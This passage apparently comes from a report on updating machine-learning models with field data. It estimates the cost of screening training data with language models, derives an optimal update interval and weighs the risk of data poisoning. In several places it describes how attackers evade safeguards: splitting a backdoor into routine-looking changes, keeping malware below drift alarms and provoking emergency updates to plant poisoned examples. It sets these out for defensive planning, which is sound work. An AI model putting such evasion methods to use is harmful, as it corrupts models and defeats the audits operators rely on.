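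Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists the company's small model at $0.10 per million input tokens. Google Cloud charges $4 for Gemini 4 Argon from December 2026. Anthropic's published discounts for repeated input imply a standard price of $8 for its strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2.

| Reader | Sample of 2.4 million | All 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $410 | $34,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $16,000 | $1.4 million |
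| Claude Fable 5.2 | $33,000 | $2.7 million |

These figures exclude the reader's answers and the instructions that go with each document. If Haiku wrote 50 tokens about each document, at $0.50 per million tokens, the answers would add $60 for the sample and $5,000 for the whole set. Anthropic halves its prices for work that can wait, so Haiku could read everything for about $20,000.

Human review costs far more. Suppose a reader wrongly flags 2 percent of documents, roughly the rate in Lamerton and Roger's test, and a person checks each flag in one minute at $60 an hour. Checking the 48,000 false alarms in the sample would cost $48,000, and checking the 4 million in the whole set would cost $4 million.

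A stronger model can check the flagged documents before people do. Gemini 4 Argon could reread 4 million documents for about $31,000, including the cost of generating short answers. If it cleared 95 percent of the harmless ones, people would have 200,000 left to check, which would cost $200,000. The total for the whole set would be about $250,000. As with any second review, this works only if the two models make different mistakes.

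Reading everything is most worthwhile when the reader is poor at recognising hostile documents. The sample contains only about three of the 250 hostile documents, so a reader that recognises one in ten would have about a 26 percent chance of finding any of them. If it read the whole set, it would find about 25.

Published costs for filtering whole training sets are scarce, but the computing required can be roughly estimated as a share of training. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and reading takes about two. A 1-billion-parameter model that reads the training data of a 13-billion-parameter model once therefore adds 2/(6 × 13), or about 2.6 percent, to the computing. For fine-tuning, Egler and colleagues' agent audited $120 jobs for $1 each, which added less than 1 percent to the cost.

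Automatic reading also protects privacy, because staff open 48,000 documents instead of 2.4 million. But if the model doing the reading runs on another company's servers, the operator has to send every document there. For medical records or private messages, an operator may need to run a weaker model on its own machines and accept more false alarms.

### How often to update

A simple formula can balance the cost of checking against the cost of waiting. Suppose each checked update costs A dollars, including the audit, retraining and tests. Suppose also that the daily loss from an outdated model grows by c dollars for each day since the last update. Over T days, the daily loss rises steadily from zero to cT, so the total loss is cT²/2. Adding the cost of one update and dividing by T gives the average daily cost:

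A/T + cT/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−A/T² + c/2 = 0, which gives T = √(2A/c)

All the dollar amounts below are illustrative. Suppose an update costs $20,000, and each day after an update a fraud filter misses 80 more fraudulent messages than it did the day before, at an average loss of $5 each. Then c is $400, and the best interval is √(40,000/400), or 10 days. The average cost is $4,000 a day, half for updates and half for losses from drift.

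The risk of poisoning can lengthen the interval, shorten it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the risk grows.

| Expected loss from poisoning | Best interval | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | $4,000 |
| $10,000 per update | 12.2 days | $4,900 |
| $1,000 for each day's data | 10 days | $5,000 |
| $100 × T² per update | 8.2 days | $4,900 |

If every update carries the same risk, however much data it contains, the expected loss adds to A, so updating less often is better. The risk might be the same for every update if the main danger is that someone tampers with a release.

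If the risk grows in proportion to the amount of data, a batch that covers T days has an expected loss of $1,000 × T. That is $1,000 a day whatever the interval, so changing the interval can't reduce it. The operator still pays this cost, which may be a reason to choose closed training instead.

If risk grows faster than batch size, shorter intervals are better. This might happen when an attacker needs to place a certain number of items in the same batch, since a longer interval gives them more time to do so. An operator who doesn't know how the risk grows can calculate the interval under several assumptions.

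The result doesn't have to be exact. In the example without poisoning, weekly updates cost about $4,260 a day, 6 percent more than the minimum. Updating every 5 days or every 20 days costs $5,000 a day, 25 percent more than the minimum. The operator could therefore misjudge c by a factor of four and still pay only 25 percent too much.

The interval between updates is different from the time that each batch spends waiting. If checking takes h days, the model is already h days out of date when the operator releases it. The average daily cost becomes

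A/T + cT/2 + ch

The last term doesn't change the best interval, but it can be large. With c at $400, a five-day check adds $2,000 a day. Shortening the check to two days would save $1,200 a day, so with updates ten days apart, the operator could spend up to $12,000 more on each update to get the faster check.

The formula assumes that losses grow steadily, but Haque and colleagues found sudden drops, which suggests that an operator facing active opponents should also watch for signs of trouble between scheduled updates. The formula is also unsuitable where one bad update could kill people, because a small error in the estimated probability could change the answer completely. The developer should first use the questions about harm and reversibility to decide whether field learning is acceptable at all.

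### Updating only when the data change

An operator can reduce the number of updates by waiting for a sign of drift. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, using models that distinguished one family of Android malware from another and samples in date order. In the most successful version, a separate program that didn't need labels learned what a batch of 50 samples normally looked like, then measured how many samples in later batches fell outside that pattern. A large change triggered retraining.

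With a small neural network, accuracy averaged 82.5 percent without retraining and 96.7 percent with retraining after every batch. Retraining only after a drift alarm gave 94.9 percent and required about 65 percent fewer updates. The models were tuned on the same samples used to measure accuracy, so all three figures are probably higher than they would be in real use.

An operator who updates a model only when a drift alarm goes off gives up some ability to notice small changes. An attacker who keeps new malware similar to old samples may avoid triggering an update, while one who sends unusual samples may trigger an update just when they have poisoned the data. A drift alarm should therefore start the normal checks, not replace them.

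### Checking risky changes more strictly

An operator could reserve the full $20,000 audit for updates that involve new data sources, alter safety behaviour or change the parameters by an unusually large amount, and use automatic tests for routine changes. If four-fifths of updates need only a $2,000 check, the average cost per update falls to $5,600, the best interval between updates from 10 days to 5.3, and the average daily cost from $4,000 to about $2,100.

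An attacker can then target the rule that separates routine changes from risky ones, for example by trying to split one harmful change into several that each seem routine. The operator therefore still needs to compare the model with a fixed older version, and should send a random selection of routine updates for full audits. A narrow backdoor may still change the model too little to qualify as risky.

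### A fixed core with a small adaptable part

A developer can keep most of a model fixed and let a small part learn quickly. ByteDance updated a shared network and the separate numbers for users and items at different speeds, though it did this to save computing and network traffic. The shared network still learned from live data. A more cautious developer could train that network only on checked batches.

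This limits how far some attacks can spread. False clicks that affect only one user's numbers do little harm to others. But an item's numbers affect everyone who might see it, so a seller with fake accounts could still promote a product. The system also adapts less well to new situations that the fixed part can't represent. If scammers move from text to voice messages, adjusting the scores of individual senders won't let a text filter process speech.

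A general-purpose model may not need frequent training. *Moirae* (2026) describes a system that runs an Android app and examines its behaviour without training on labelled malware. Its accuracy stayed between about 87 and 92 percent on apps from 2017 to 2021, while that of a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92.5 to 61.5 percent. However, the new system missed about 23 percent of malware from 2021, partly because some apps showed no malicious behaviour during the examination. The test also used old apps, so it doesn't show how the system would perform on malware written after its underlying models were developed.

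### Simulated field data

Developers can train a system in simulations of the situations it will meet, which keeps live users from influencing training and avoids exposing their data. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated programming environments, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say this has worked very well. They added live learning because they find it much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it.

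GitHub took a different approach to improving how its rival tool, Copilot, suggests a programmer's next edit. It trained the model on unlabelled code and used an automatic grader to score the results. This avoids a live reward that any user can influence, but the model can learn the grader's mistakes.

Simulation works best when the developer understands the situation well enough to reproduce it. It is much less useful for conditions nobody anticipated, which are often the reason for wanting field data. The developer should regularly compare simulation results with results on a small, checked sample of field data, and update the simulation if they diverge.

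### Saving on human labels or relying on a built-in defence

Choosing which apps to label can also save analysts' time. Chen, Ding and Wagner got better performance from the same 200 labels a month by labelling the apps their detector was least certain about. In one setting, this cut the labelling needed for the same performance to an eighth. An attacker could exploit this method by sending many harmless apps that confuse the detector, so some labels should go to a random sample.

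Removing people altogether is riskier. A system called DroidEvolver saved labelling costs by treating its own verdicts on new apps as correct. Chen, Ding and Wagner explain that later researchers found it quickly poisoned itself. Each mistake became training data for the next update, so no attacker was needed.

A built-in defence used instead of isolation can also reduce accuracy when there is no attack. When Nwokoye and colleagues repeated their test with distorted measurements instead of false labels, the defence cut one detector's accuracy from 94 to 69 percent with no attack, but raised another's from 89 to 95 percent. Such a defence needs testing on clean data as well as poisoned data.

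### Emergency updates with a later audit

Sometimes waiting for a full check does more harm than releasing an update early. Suppose a fault costs $50,000 a day and a normal check takes five days, so waiting costs $250,000. If an unchecked repair has a 1 percent chance of introducing a fault that would cost $2 million, the expected loss from releasing it is $20,000, so an early release is reasonable. If the new fault could cost $50 million, the expected loss is $500,000, and the operator should wait. The 1 percent is a guess, so the operator should try a range of values.

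The emergency change should be as small as possible. Blocking an address or temporarily switching off a feature is safer than training on a new batch, because people can see exactly what the change does. If retraining is unavoidable, the operator can limit the data to trusted sources and release the retrained system to the affected users first. The release should expire automatically after a few days unless it passes the full audit.

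This approach removes protection when the operator is under the most pressure. An attacker might deliberately cause an emergency, for example by flooding a filter with a new kind of spam and placing poisoned examples among user reports. Emergency releases should therefore still need a second person's approval. The operator should also count how often they use the exception, because if half of all updates are emergencies, the normal check is too slow.
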